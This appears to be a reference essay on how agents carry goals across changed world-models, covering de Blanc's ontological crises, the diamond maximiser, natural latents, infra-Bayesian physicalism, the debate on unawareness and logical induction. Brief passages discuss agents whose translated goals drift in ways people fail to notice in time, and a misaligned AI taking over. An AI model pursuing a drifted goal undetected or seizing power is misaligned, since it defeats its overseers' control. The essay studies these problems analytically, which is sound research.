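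When an agent replaces the model that defines its goal, it can't plan towards that goal until it resolves what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. In de Blanc's first example, an agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and which may not refer to atoms at all, so the old formula no longer has an input. AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are percepts, which stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc wants goals about the world itself, not a signal that stands in for it.

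### Translating a goal from four places to five

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action and the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a percept, with probabilities that depend on the new state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a single matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of each percept in each state.

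In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it gives each new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $o$. The new state's utility is then an average of old utilities:

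$$U_1(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. $\phi$ should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same. He expects the second case to be common because both models describe the same reality.

The method also uses a map from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict a move in the five-place corridor, for instance, the agent translates its position into the four-place model, makes the move there and translates the result back. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise the errors of these simulations, together with the mismatch in what the agent would see:

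$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures the extra log loss one should expect from predicting with the second distribution when outcomes follow the first. (The printed formula has both maps in the two percept terms, where the sizes of the matrices don't match. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

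De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. Different searches produced different results. The table shows the best map from ten runs and what it does to three goals. De Blanc considers only the first goal, and the other two columns are this reference's calculations from his matrix.

| New place | Old place | "Right end" | "Second from the left" | "Third from the left" |
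|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal. The right end of the new corridor has utility 1 and every other place has utility 0, so the agent walks to the right end as before.

The middle place fits less well. A left move from there should lead to place two, but when simulated in the old model it leads to the left end with probability 0.51 and to place two with probability only 0.35. This adds about 1.5 bits to the total. Some such error is unavoidable, because four states can't fully represent five places. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the ends but not for the middle place. In his figures, the middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only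 0.276, and is more likely to come back as place two or place four.

### Goals that translate badly

The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. The second place from the left looks the same as its neighbour, so the translation has to use the connections between places. It assigns a utility of 1 to place two and 0.503 to place three.

That half-credit changes what the agent does. It can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so it can visit place two at most every other step. In the old corridor, it could do this by going back and forth either between places one and two or between places two and three, and both gave an average utility of 0.5 a step. After the translation, the first still gives 0.5 but the second gives about 0.75. The agent now prefers the middle of the corridor, which was not part of its original goal.

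A different problem arises with the third place from the left, which in a corridor of four places is also the second from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different places, and the translation maps the old place to the second from the right. If the programmer had counted from the left, the agent would now go to the wrong place. The four-place model couldn't record which way she had counted. The agent might have learned this from a label on the state, but the method ignores labels by design.

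Because the translation averages old values, it also can't make a new state worth more than the best old state or less than the worst. Suppose the greenhouse controller's old model has only moist soil, worth 1, and dry soil, worth 0, and its new model adds waterlogged soil. The owner would value waterlogged soil at −0.5, but the translation must give it a value between 0 and 1. The method therefore can't help an agent whose old model left out something bad.

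De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and applies it only to finite state models. He also assumes fixed sets of action and percept symbols and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, so the method doesn't cover a new output symbol like the one for the greenhouse vent. Other open questions include how to handle continuous models and models whose time steps differ in length.

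In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one early reader thought that choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms was at least highly premature. Another liked the idea of matching models by their behaviour but asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. When no map is perfect, a different measure of error could divide the middle place differently and so change the translated goal.

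### Diamonds in a world without atoms

More computing power would not remove the difficulty. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since one can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

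Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that are bound to exactly four others. The agent then discovers nuclear physics and builds a model with no type-6 objects. With common sense, it would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that a bond was a sharing of electrons. Finding a general rule that makes such corrections is the *utility rebinding problem*. An agent could face this problem without any new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

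Even a good rule would have to cover cases that the old ontology didn't contain. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The atomic definition doesn't determine whether a diamond made of it counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms, it will have the same problem identifying them.

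Failed translations vary in how dangerous they are. An agent that can no longer make sense of its world can't do much harm, but this is unlikely, because its own observations led it to the new model. An agent might instead understand the world but have a scrambled utility function whose value it can't influence. For example, the temperature agent might assign wildly different values to microscopic states that have the same temperature, which it can't choose between. If the agent can influence the scrambled utility, it will pursue an alien goal competently, though the goal may be strange enough for people to notice. The worst case may be a new goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people are less likely to notice the change in time. With only a little noise, some safeguards written into the goal may keep working. The corridor agent's new preference for place three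 is an error of this last kind.

An agent that is almost certain it can't influence its utility may still be harmful. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999999 to models in which nothing it does affects the amount of diamond. It then ranks its actions entirely by what they would achieve in the remaining models. The low probability of those models multiplies every difference in expected utility between actions by one millionth, which doesn't change the ranking, so the agent would work as hard as if it were certain that one of those models was true.

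### An agent that never gives up its old terms

One reply is that the crisis arises only because something replaces the agent's model. If a designer states the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, the agent never leaves that ontology. When observations surprise it, the agent either becomes increasingly confused or, if its prior is rich enough, finds a way to explain them in the old terms. Its utility function still applies in both cases.

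The diamond maximiser illustrates the second possibility. Suppose every hypothesis in its prior describes a universe of classical atoms that contains one computer running the agent. A known rule converts the simulated light that reaches the agent's camera into percepts. The agent then performs experiments in quantum physics. None of its hypotheses has quantum laws, but some describe a universe with an enormous machine that simulates a quantum world and sends the results to the camera. The simplest such hypothesis gains weight, and the agent tries to maximise the diamond in the outer universe, where the machine is. A diamond in the laboratory doesn't meet the agent's definition of diamond, because the laboratory exists only as data inside the machine.

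Part of this reply is right if the agent has a universal prior. Classical atoms can form a computer, so if the hypothetical universes can be large enough, every computable pattern of percepts occurs in some of them. Suppose the computer adds 1,000 bits to the shortest description of the quantum world. The limit on the agent's extra log loss then rises by only 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs. The agent will therefore not become more and more confused. It also always has a defined utility function, so it faces no crisis.

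But the goal may no longer mean what the designers intended, a possibility the reply leaves open. The corridor gives a small example, constructed for this reference. Suppose an agent always assumes there are four places but allows for some being longer than others. When it finds that walking from one end to the other takes four moves instead of three, it has two equally simple explanations. Either place two or place three might be double length, so that crossing it takes an extra move.

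| Position in the real corridor | If place two is double length | If place three is double length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place one | Place one |
| 2 | Place two | Place two |
| 3 | Place two | Place three |
| 4 | Place three | Place three |
| 5 | Place four | Place four |

Both explanations describe five positions in a row with the same readings, so they make the same predictions whatever the agent does. No evidence can change the odds between them, as with the newts under the greenhouse floor. If the goal is to stand in place two and the first explanation has weight $w$, position 2 is worth 1 and position 3 is worth $w$. With equal weights, $w$ is 0.5, close to the 0.503 from de Blanc's map. The agent has the same unintended preference for the middle of the corridor, even though its model was never replaced. Programs of different lengths would give a different $w$, and neither the prior nor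 the evidence reflects what the programmer meant by "place two".

A designer might try to avoid such strange hypotheses by admitting every program as a hypothesis, as AIXI's prior does. The agent could then represent quantum fields directly. But no general rule finds the diamonds inside an arbitrary program, even one that contains a perfect simulation of the world, so the utility function would lose the referent that a restricted ontology gives it. Causal models may offer a compromise, because a designer can refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond" in one of them. This would still fail if the best causal model described a computer running some other program.

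Another design builds the translation into the prior. The designer writes an ontology whose laws are loose enough to fit many worlds, and every hypothesis must include a map from its own states to those of the ontology. The agent uses this map to evaluate the reward. Both explanations of the long corridor have this form. The goal is then defined under every hypothesis, but what one can guarantee about the agent is an open question when two hypotheses predict the same percepts but have different maps.

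### What people's own concepts refer to

An agent that replaces its model has to carry its goal from the old model to the new one. An AI system that tries to serve a person has a similar problem, because the person's goal is defined in terms of her model and the system uses a different one. *The Pointers Problem* describes this problem for an idealised person who maximises expected utility with a causal model of the world. Most variables in her model are *latent*, meaning that she infers them and never observes them. For example, she infers from the light reaching her eyes that there are trees and other people. Her utility function takes these latent variables as input.

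She wants other people to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her, so her utility function seems to take the actual state of the world as its input. Yet the variables in that function exist only in her model, which may be wrong. If she values the happiness of ghosts, and there are none, it isn't clear what satisfying that value would mean. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" means.

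If a system adopts a person's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the things she values. Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't help, because she can rank only what she notices. If the same massacre is reported in one world and unreported in another, she may rank the second world higher because she doesn't notice the massacre there, and the system may conclude that she prefers massacres to go unreported.

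Her model can also contain things she has never thought about. It could work like a program that fills in details only when she needs them, so that it covers a stranger in a distant city whom she has never considered. She then values his happiness although nothing she does affects or reveals it. On this account, a person can be unaware of someone in the everyday sense while her utility function already covers him, much as Mahtani's visitor to the flat already had dispositions about a second tenant.

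*The Pointers Problem* states a difficulty and proves nothing about how to solve it, but it does offer a reason for hope. Unlike ghosts, trees form a repeating pattern, and examining one gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could therefore notice the pattern and find it useful.

It might also be wrong to impose a general rule for matching variables on someone. People sometimes learn that a thing they valued doesn't exist, and they have their own views about how to go on. A person who stops believing in ghosts might decide that her offerings were really for the living members of her family. A system could try to learn how she would want to handle such discoveries, and it could use her prior as well as her utility function. If the evidence for the system's model would convince her, a system that reasoned from her prior would reach the same conclusion from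 that evidence.

### Concepts that any adequate model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove which conditions guarantee that a variable in one model has a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so that they are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*.

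Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses. The theorem is that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a second condition, *redundancy*. Redundancy requires that she could work out her latent's value from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Redundancy is sufficient because $X_1$ and $X_2$ share information only through Bob's latent. Both observables determine Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must determine it too. To see why redundancy is also necessary, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This is allowed because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so $X_1$ must determine her latent. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

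Temperature, the quantity de Blanc's physicist seemed to lose, is approximately a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, all small chunks give nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent. So if a quantum theory agrees with the classical one about both chunks, and some variable in the quantum theory explains the connection between them, that variable must nearly determine the temperature. The agent could then evaluate its old goal in the new theory without having to find atoms there.

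The theorem also covers such approximations. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of tosses. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

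Wentworth and Lorell's theory has no utility function, so its usefulness for goals depends on whether the things people care about are natural latents. The theory's assumptions exclude several kinds of things people care about. Alice's and Bob's models must agree about the observables, but a model is often replaced because its predictions were wrong. The four-place and five-place corridors give different times for walking from one end to the other, so the theorem can't be applied to that whole journey. The result is useful only if the new theory shares at least two correct predictions with the old one.

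The redundancy condition is also hard for values to meet. If the observables are the greenhouse controller's readings, any exact natural latent is a function of those readings, and a universal prior already assigns it a probability. The newts affect no reading, so they can't be a natural latent of the readings. Mildew that slows drying in only one bed also fails, because the other bed's readings contain no information about it. Two observables have an exact natural latent only if they share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and they are independent given that quantity. Some pairs have no such quantity.

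It is also unclear how many everyday concepts are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says that work on natural latents has too few concrete examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. Temperature and the bias of a coin fit the definition well, but chairs may not, since a stool and an airline seat have little in common except that a person can sit on them.

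### Valuing computations instead of things

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a decision theory for agents that are part of the physical world, assigns value to computations rather than physical states. Each hypothesis may describe the world with its own set of physical states, such as particles in one and fields in another, so a utility function on physical states would have to change with every hypothesis. The theory instead uses a loss function, in which lower is better, that depends on what programs output and which facts about those outputs the physical world makes manifest.

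In this theory, which computations the world is running depends on whether different outputs would make a difference to the physical state. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. If the two probabilities were equal, the lamp would carry no information about the output, and the program might not be running at all. Here they differ by 0.7, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3. The general rule, called the *bridge transform*, uses sets of probability distributions, and a policy is evaluated by the worst distribution in the set. This is because with ordinary probabilities the transform would count nearly every program as always running.

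A diamond maximiser of this kind starts with a theory of physics that defines diamond, such as classical chemistry. A history described by that theory counts as real if the physical world carries out the computation that simulates it. A quantum world could then contain diamonds if it carries out the computations of chemistry, whatever its basic states are. The designer still has to choose the defining theory. Definitions of diamond based on hardness and on molecular structure may agree in the actual universe but disagree in others. How to treat a defining theory that involves chance is also an open problem.

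The proofs so far mostly concern finite sets. They show that the bridge transform always exists, and that describing the same world in more detail can reveal further computations but never removes one already found. For an agent that is separate from its environment, the theory gives the same expected losses as the usual approach, under some conditions on the environment and on what the agent's computer reports. No one has yet proved that such an agent would learn faster than an ordinary one, though the hope that it would was one motivation for the theory. The agent's actions and observations still come from fixed finite sets, so the theory doesn't solve the problem of new actions. The theory also assumes that value belongs to computations, a philosophical claim that the mathematics doesn't support or undermine.

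The theory also restricts what an agent can value. The bridge transform can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal another computation. The loss function must therefore never increase when more computations run. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Having both must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst outcome, however unpleasant the rooms are. More generally, the destruction of everything is the worst possibility, and adding a separate world never makes things worse.

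Many people's preferences don't fit this rule. If the newts under the greenhouse lived in constant pain, the owner might prefer a tank with no newts, but no permitted loss function can represent that preference. Perhaps the formalism needs changing, or perhaps people don't reason as the theory requires. Or someone who prefers oblivion to a terrible life may assign some probability to an afterlife, so that death isn't the worst outcome she can imagine. The remaining option is to accept the rule and conclude that the owner is mistaken about the newts.

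## Unawareness or unfinished computation?

The father in the chess example needed only time to calculate, not a new concept, to find his mate in four. If all unawareness were like that, it would be an ordinary limit on computing power, and an ideal agent would not be unaware of anything. West (2026) defends a view of this kind in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*.

In one of his examples, you know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie. Someone then points out that a campaign against beef may therefore increase the total days animals spend in factory farms. You have received no new evidence, and a perfect Bayesian would already have drawn the conclusion. You may still be right to change your mind, because you had never put the two facts together.

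### A bound on reversals

Suppose you are comparing two actions, A and B. Let $v$ be your current estimate of how much better A is, and let $V^*$ be the estimate you would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that you can't predict which way further reflection will move your estimate. If you expect more thought to lower it, you should lower it now. A sequence of estimates with no predictable drift is called a *martingale*:

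$$E[v_{n+1}\mid v_1,\dots,v_n]=v_n$$

West supports the assumption with a betting argument. A bookmaker who knew how your estimates would drift could trade with you before and after each change and make a sure profit.

Let $R$ be the total squared movement you still expect. Suppose two considerations remain. The first will move your estimate by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, each equally likely to move it up or down. Then $R=0.64+0.36=1$. Since neither movement helps to predict the direction of the other, $R$ is also the variance of $V^*$ around $v$. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity falls far below its average, given only its variance. If $v$ is positive, it gives

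$$P(V^*\le 0)\le\frac{1}{1+v^2/R}$$

With $v=3$ and $R=1$, the chance that unlimited reflection would overturn your preference for A is at most 1/10. No better bound is possible from these two numbers alone, because $V^*$ might be 0 with probability 1/10 and 10/3 with probability 9/10, which gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The chance is often much lower. In the example with two considerations, it is zero because $V^*$ can't fall below 1.6.

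The inequality holds for any distribution with that mean and variance, but you have to supply $R$. West bases $R$ on how much your estimates have changed so far, and he assumes that you tend to think of the largest considerations first. If you were choosing between two AI safety projects, you would start with how quickly each could finish and how useful its results would be. You would ask only much later which project seems cooler to your friend Bob. But Bob might become an influential politician, which would make his opinion the most important consideration. West replies that your model of the world would then have been wrong, but that, given that model, you were right to leave Bob's opinion until late.

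This assumption, which West himself calls controversial, matters a great deal. Suppose the first consideration moves your estimate by 2, each later one moves it half as far as the one before, and your estimate is 3 after the third. The remaining squared movements add up to 1/12, so the chance of a reversal is at most 1 in 109, and you can stop thinking if you accept a 1 per cent risk. A one-in-ten chance that some late consideration will move the estimate by 6, in either direction, would add 3.6 to $R$ and raise the bound to about 29 per cent.

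As evidence for the assumption, West says he finds few cases in which people thought hard about a question and only much later noticed a decisive consideration they could have worked out from facts they already had. He acknowledges that a convincing set of cases is hard to assemble. He also allows that the bound may not be small, and that a well-considered choice may still be bad if it rests on poor information.

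### The chess engine

Chess engines already decide when to stop searching. In one of West's positions, a bishop capture looks best because it wins a pawn, but a pinned knight makes it a blunder. Stockfish searches in rounds and takes longer if its top-ranked move keeps changing. In West's example, the top move changes from a knight move to a bishop move in round 16, so Stockfish continues. The knight move returns to the top in round 18 and is still there in round 20, so Stockfish stops after three rounds with the same top move and plays it.

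In the discussion of West's essay, Jim Buhler asked what change to the analogy would make the argument fail, and suggested hiding the opponent's pieces. West answered that Cantelli's inequality would still apply. That seems right if $V^*$ is the expected value of a move given what the player can see. West also wanted to test an engine with different settings, because the analogy would be weaker if the stopping rule worked only when precisely tuned.

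Pedro Afonso objected that engines judge positions well because their developers trained them on many games, and that they can fail badly on positions unlike those. The future may be unlike anything in our experience. West conceded that the estimate used in the inequality depends on such experience, but maintained that the inequality itself does not. The concession is important because a count of how often the preferred move has changed is evidence about $R$ only if past changes are a good guide to future ones.

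Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves and a fixed definition of winning, and every consequence of a move follows from the rules. It therefore shows how to handle unfinished computation when nothing else is missing. A game in which somebody might add a new piece halfway through would be a closer analogy to the greenhouse vent.

### Outcomes that are too coarse

West is replying to DiGiovanni (2025), who argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that our hypotheses about the distant future are too coarse to evaluate. DiGiovanni is concerned with people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time. The hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers very different futures. In one, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves 1 per cent for humans. One reasonable probability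 distribution might give these futures weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might give the reverse. DiGiovanni thinks choosing between them would be arbitrary.

He therefore keeps all of them and calculates an expected value under each. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution. Suppose a strategy gains 1 in the first future and loses 1 in the second, compared with doing nothing. Its expected advantage is 0.6 under one distribution and −0.6 under the other, so there is no single $v$ to put into West's inequality.

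Dividing the hypotheses more finely does little to help. DiGiovanni considers campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which could prevent atrocities against AI systems but could also win misaligned systems the sympathy they need to take power. One could classify futures by how hard it is to identify sentience, how sympathetic the public is and how cooperative the systems are. If each is treated as a yes-or-no feature, these three give eight categories, and twenty such features would give more than a million. Nobody could assess that many, and each category would still contain both good and bad cases.

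The catch-all of unnamed possibilities raises a further problem. DiGiovanni argues that the hypotheses people do think of are a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss. If so, the considerations that have changed people's minds may be a poor guide to the ones still to come, which makes $R$ hard to estimate.

West and DiGiovanni had already discussed their disagreement in July, in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's public question session, *AMA* (2026). West asked for a clear case in which a new consideration had reversed a confident verdict, and DiGiovanni suggested the switch from beef to smaller animals. West said that he had known of that problem for many years, and that he thought people in his community had mostly revised their estimates of known risks and had seldom discovered new hypotheses. DiGiovanni replied that many of these people had known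 of the risks only coarsely, and had given them too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways things could go wrong. Both accounts fit the same history, so we can't tell from that history alone which is right.

### Awareness growth and logical updates

Defenders of the distinction between awareness growth and logical updates often illustrate it with the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. Someone who thinks of this for the first time becomes aware of a new way the world could be. If she later realises that her own assumptions make it probable, she has made a logical update. The two can occur together. A person who has thought of simulations only as video games might realise that scientists could run them to study the past, which refines her hypothesis and may lead her to raise its probability.

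Some growth in awareness hardly affects decisions. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of regime change in a country from how often it has happened elsewhere. A natural disaster then brings down the government, something she had never imagined. If her historical cases included governments that fell after disasters, her estimate already allowed for the possibility.

These examples concern people, whereas an ideal agent with a universal prior already gives weight to programs that predict any visible glitch a simulation might produce. If the simulation leaves no trace, the mixture has no separate probability for the simulation, just as it has none for the newts, and more computation won't provide one.

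### What unlimited computation would deliver

One can distinguish unfinished computation from other gaps by asking whether the agent would make the discovery with unlimited computation but the same data, actions and utility function.

| Discovery | Example | Would unlimited computation deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| A plan made of known actions | A watering schedule nobody had considered | Yes |
| A new output symbol | "Open", for the roof vent | No |
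| An outcome that the history determines | A dry spell | Yes |
| An outcome that the history leaves open | Mildew that the soil sensor can't identify | No |
| A valued feature that existing values imply | Harm to newts, if the utility function already penalises harm to any animal | Yes |
| A valued feature that existing values don't imply | Harm to newts, if the utility function counts only moist readings and waterings | No |

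The first four answers follow from the earlier sections on actions and outcomes. If the designer had reserved a symbol for the vent, the controller would have nothing to add to its action set, but it might still need to try the vent to learn its effects.

The need for evidence is a separate matter. In the July session, one participant mentioned alchemists who were looking for eternal life and discovered gunpowder. Thinking harder about their existing observations might not have told them that the mixture would explode. An ideal agent in their place would have been uncertain about the explosion but not unaware of it, because it would have given some weight to programs that predicted one. It could then have learned by experiment whether those programs were right.

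The last two rows of the table depend on what the agent's values already imply. If the owner specified a utility function on hidden states that penalizes harming any animal, then working out that newts are animals is a logical step. A controller that counts moist readings has no such penalty to apply to newts. Spreading weight over many utility functions doesn't help if none of them takes the relevant feature as input.

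The boundary is harder to draw for a person. The gardener who spares frogs may find on reflection that her reasons apply to newts too, or she may start to care about newts only after spending an afternoon watching them. West's view covers the first case. To cover the second, he would have to count her new concern as a conclusion she was always going to reach, and it isn't clear what calculation would have led her to it.

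### When the verdict itself changes

West's bound limits the distance between an estimate and a fixed target, $V^*$. He takes the target from DiGiovanni, who holds that to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself would prefer A too. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, which also responds to DiGiovanni, describes that idealised preference as the verdict of a better-informed evaluator. But an evaluator who can take all the consequences into account may have concepts that you lack, and you might settle on a different verdict through your own reflection. $R$ would then be too small, because it includes only the movements that your reflection produces.

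Even an ideal agent's verdict may not be a single number because, as DiGiovanni says in *AMA*, the universal prior itself may be irreducibly imprecise. This could matter in the newt example, where the choice of universal machine can reverse the verdict on draining the tank even though every calculation is finished.

The bound also assumes a fixed utility function. Suppose the greenhouse controller has finished all its calculations and values watering at 0.7 and waiting at 0.4. Then $v=0.3$ and $R=0$, so the chance of a reversal is zero. Once the owner learns about waterlogging, watering is worth only 0.25 to her, so its advantage over waiting falls to −0.15. The bound was correct for the original utility function, because further calculation would not have changed the ranking, but it doesn't apply to the one the owner now wants the controller to use.

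She could try to allow for such changes in advance. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some distinction she has missed will move the advantage by 0.45, as waterlogging did, with either direction equally likely. Then $R$ is about 0.02, and the chance of a reversal is at most 18 per cent. This is a sensible precaution if she has a long record of similar surprises. But she has to get both the one-in-ten chance and the 0.45 from somewhere other than the controller's hypotheses.

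She also needs a new reason to assume that the changes have no predictable direction. If you foresee that more thought will lower your estimate, you already have a reason to lower it, but you may have no reason to change what you want now just because you foresee wanting something different later. The man who stays out of the bar expects that he would want wine more once he was inside, but he needn't want it more now. The betting argument doesn't carry over, because a bet on $V^*$ needs a fixed rule for deciding who wins, and here that rule changes.

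The size of the movement that goes into $R$ also depends on the units of utility. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves all choices the same, but it would turn the owner's −0.15 into −0.3. In the waterlogging case, the two functions have a common scale because both assign 0 to dry soil and 1 to healthy moist soil. If a change in values left no such fixed points, one could still say which action was better under the new function, but the variance would have no clear meaning.

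A new action is easier to deal with. When the owner connects the vent, the comparison between watering and waiting doesn't change, and any bound on its reversal still holds. But if opening the vent is worth 0.9, the controller should open it instead of watering or waiting.

### A probability for every sentence

West's martingale assumption needs a theory of how to reason before a calculation is complete, which ordinary probability theory doesn't provide. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

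"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a chosen formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can generate efficiently will make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a *logical inductor* learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

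One of their theorems resembles West's assumption. Let $\phi_n$ be a sentence that the inductor considers on day $n$, let $P_n$ be its probabilities on that day, and let $f(n)$ be some later day. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n)-E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences. In the long run, the inductor's probability today matches the probability it expects to have later. But West needs this to hold for a particular estimate at a particular time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one could set every probability to zero on day 23 and the inductor would still meet their definition. Nor does the algorithm choose what to think about next, so it gives no support to the assumption that the largest considerations come first.

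Logical induction helps to show how much computation could achieve, and it is the kind of reasoning West has in mind. The language of arithmetic can express claims about the output of any program. So if an outcome is a computable function of a finite history, the inductor can give probabilities to claims about that function before anyone names the outcome. If the controller has a fixed, computable utility function, arithmetic can also express the claim that one policy scores more than another over the next day, and the inductor can estimate the probability of that claim long before the calculation ends.

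The inductor can also match a universal prior's coverage of observations, but only if the designer sets aside symbols for them. If the language includes an unused symbol for each future bit of input, then the inductor's limiting probability for any string of bits is at least a fixed fraction of the universal prior's. The designer might use some of these symbols for a webcam and keep the rest of the language for mathematics. This is the same method as reserving output symbols for devices that don't exist yet, and it works only for symbols that are in the language from the start.

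A symbol also needs a connection to the world. The algorithm receives its evidence as facts about numbered sentences, for instance that either sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true. If the designer adds a sentence meant to say that newts live in the tank, and nothing ever proves or refutes it, the inductor's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a minimum for this probability, which depends on the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The theorem doesn't determine whether the probability is high enough to make the controller leave the tank alone.

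A sufficiently rich language could contain a sentence for every concept anyone has defined, and for many that nobody has. The controller would still need an output connected to the vent to open it. And assigning a high probability to the sentence "newts matter" would not affect the controller's choices unless its utility function already depended on that sentence.

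## Commitments made before the action or value was known

Once the owner has connected the vent and the designer has rebuilt the mixture, the greenhouse controller can start opening the vent within the hour. But an agent that has already committed to a policy must first decide whether to keep that commitment, because discovering a new action or value may change which policy it would have wanted to commit to.

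An *updateless* agent follows the policy that ranks best under its prior and doesn't choose again after each observation. It still reacts to what it sees, since a policy can assign different actions to different histories. But it compares policies from its standpoint at "time 0", before it had observed anything, when it may not have conceived of the action or value that now matters.

### A driver who commits to daring

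Macé and colleagues study the question in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. One driver, the predictor, moves first. It perfectly foresees how the other driver, Alice, will respond, and chooses its best move given her policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

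If Alice waits to see what the predictor does, she will swerve whenever it dares, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. If her policy is instead to dare whatever the predictor does, it foresees a crash and swerves, and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore commits to daring, even though daring would get her −10 if the predictor ever dared.

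No policy deters a predictor that dares whatever Alice does. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", although it need not be irrational. It might have a taste for crashes, or it might have committed itself to daring before Alice committed herself. If $p$ is the probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's two main policies are worth

$$U(\text{dare})=-10p,\qquad U(\text{swerve})=-1$$

Swerving is worth −1 to Alice because both types of predictor dare when they expect her to swerve. She should commit to daring if $p$ is below 1/10 and to swerving if $p$ is above 1/10.

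The normal predictor's move depends on an action Alice hasn't taken yet, so the predictor is not an environment in the sense used for AIXI. A prior for an updateless agent has to range over hypotheses that take the agent's whole policy as input. These hypotheses still need a fixed list of actions.

### Keeping or revising the commitment

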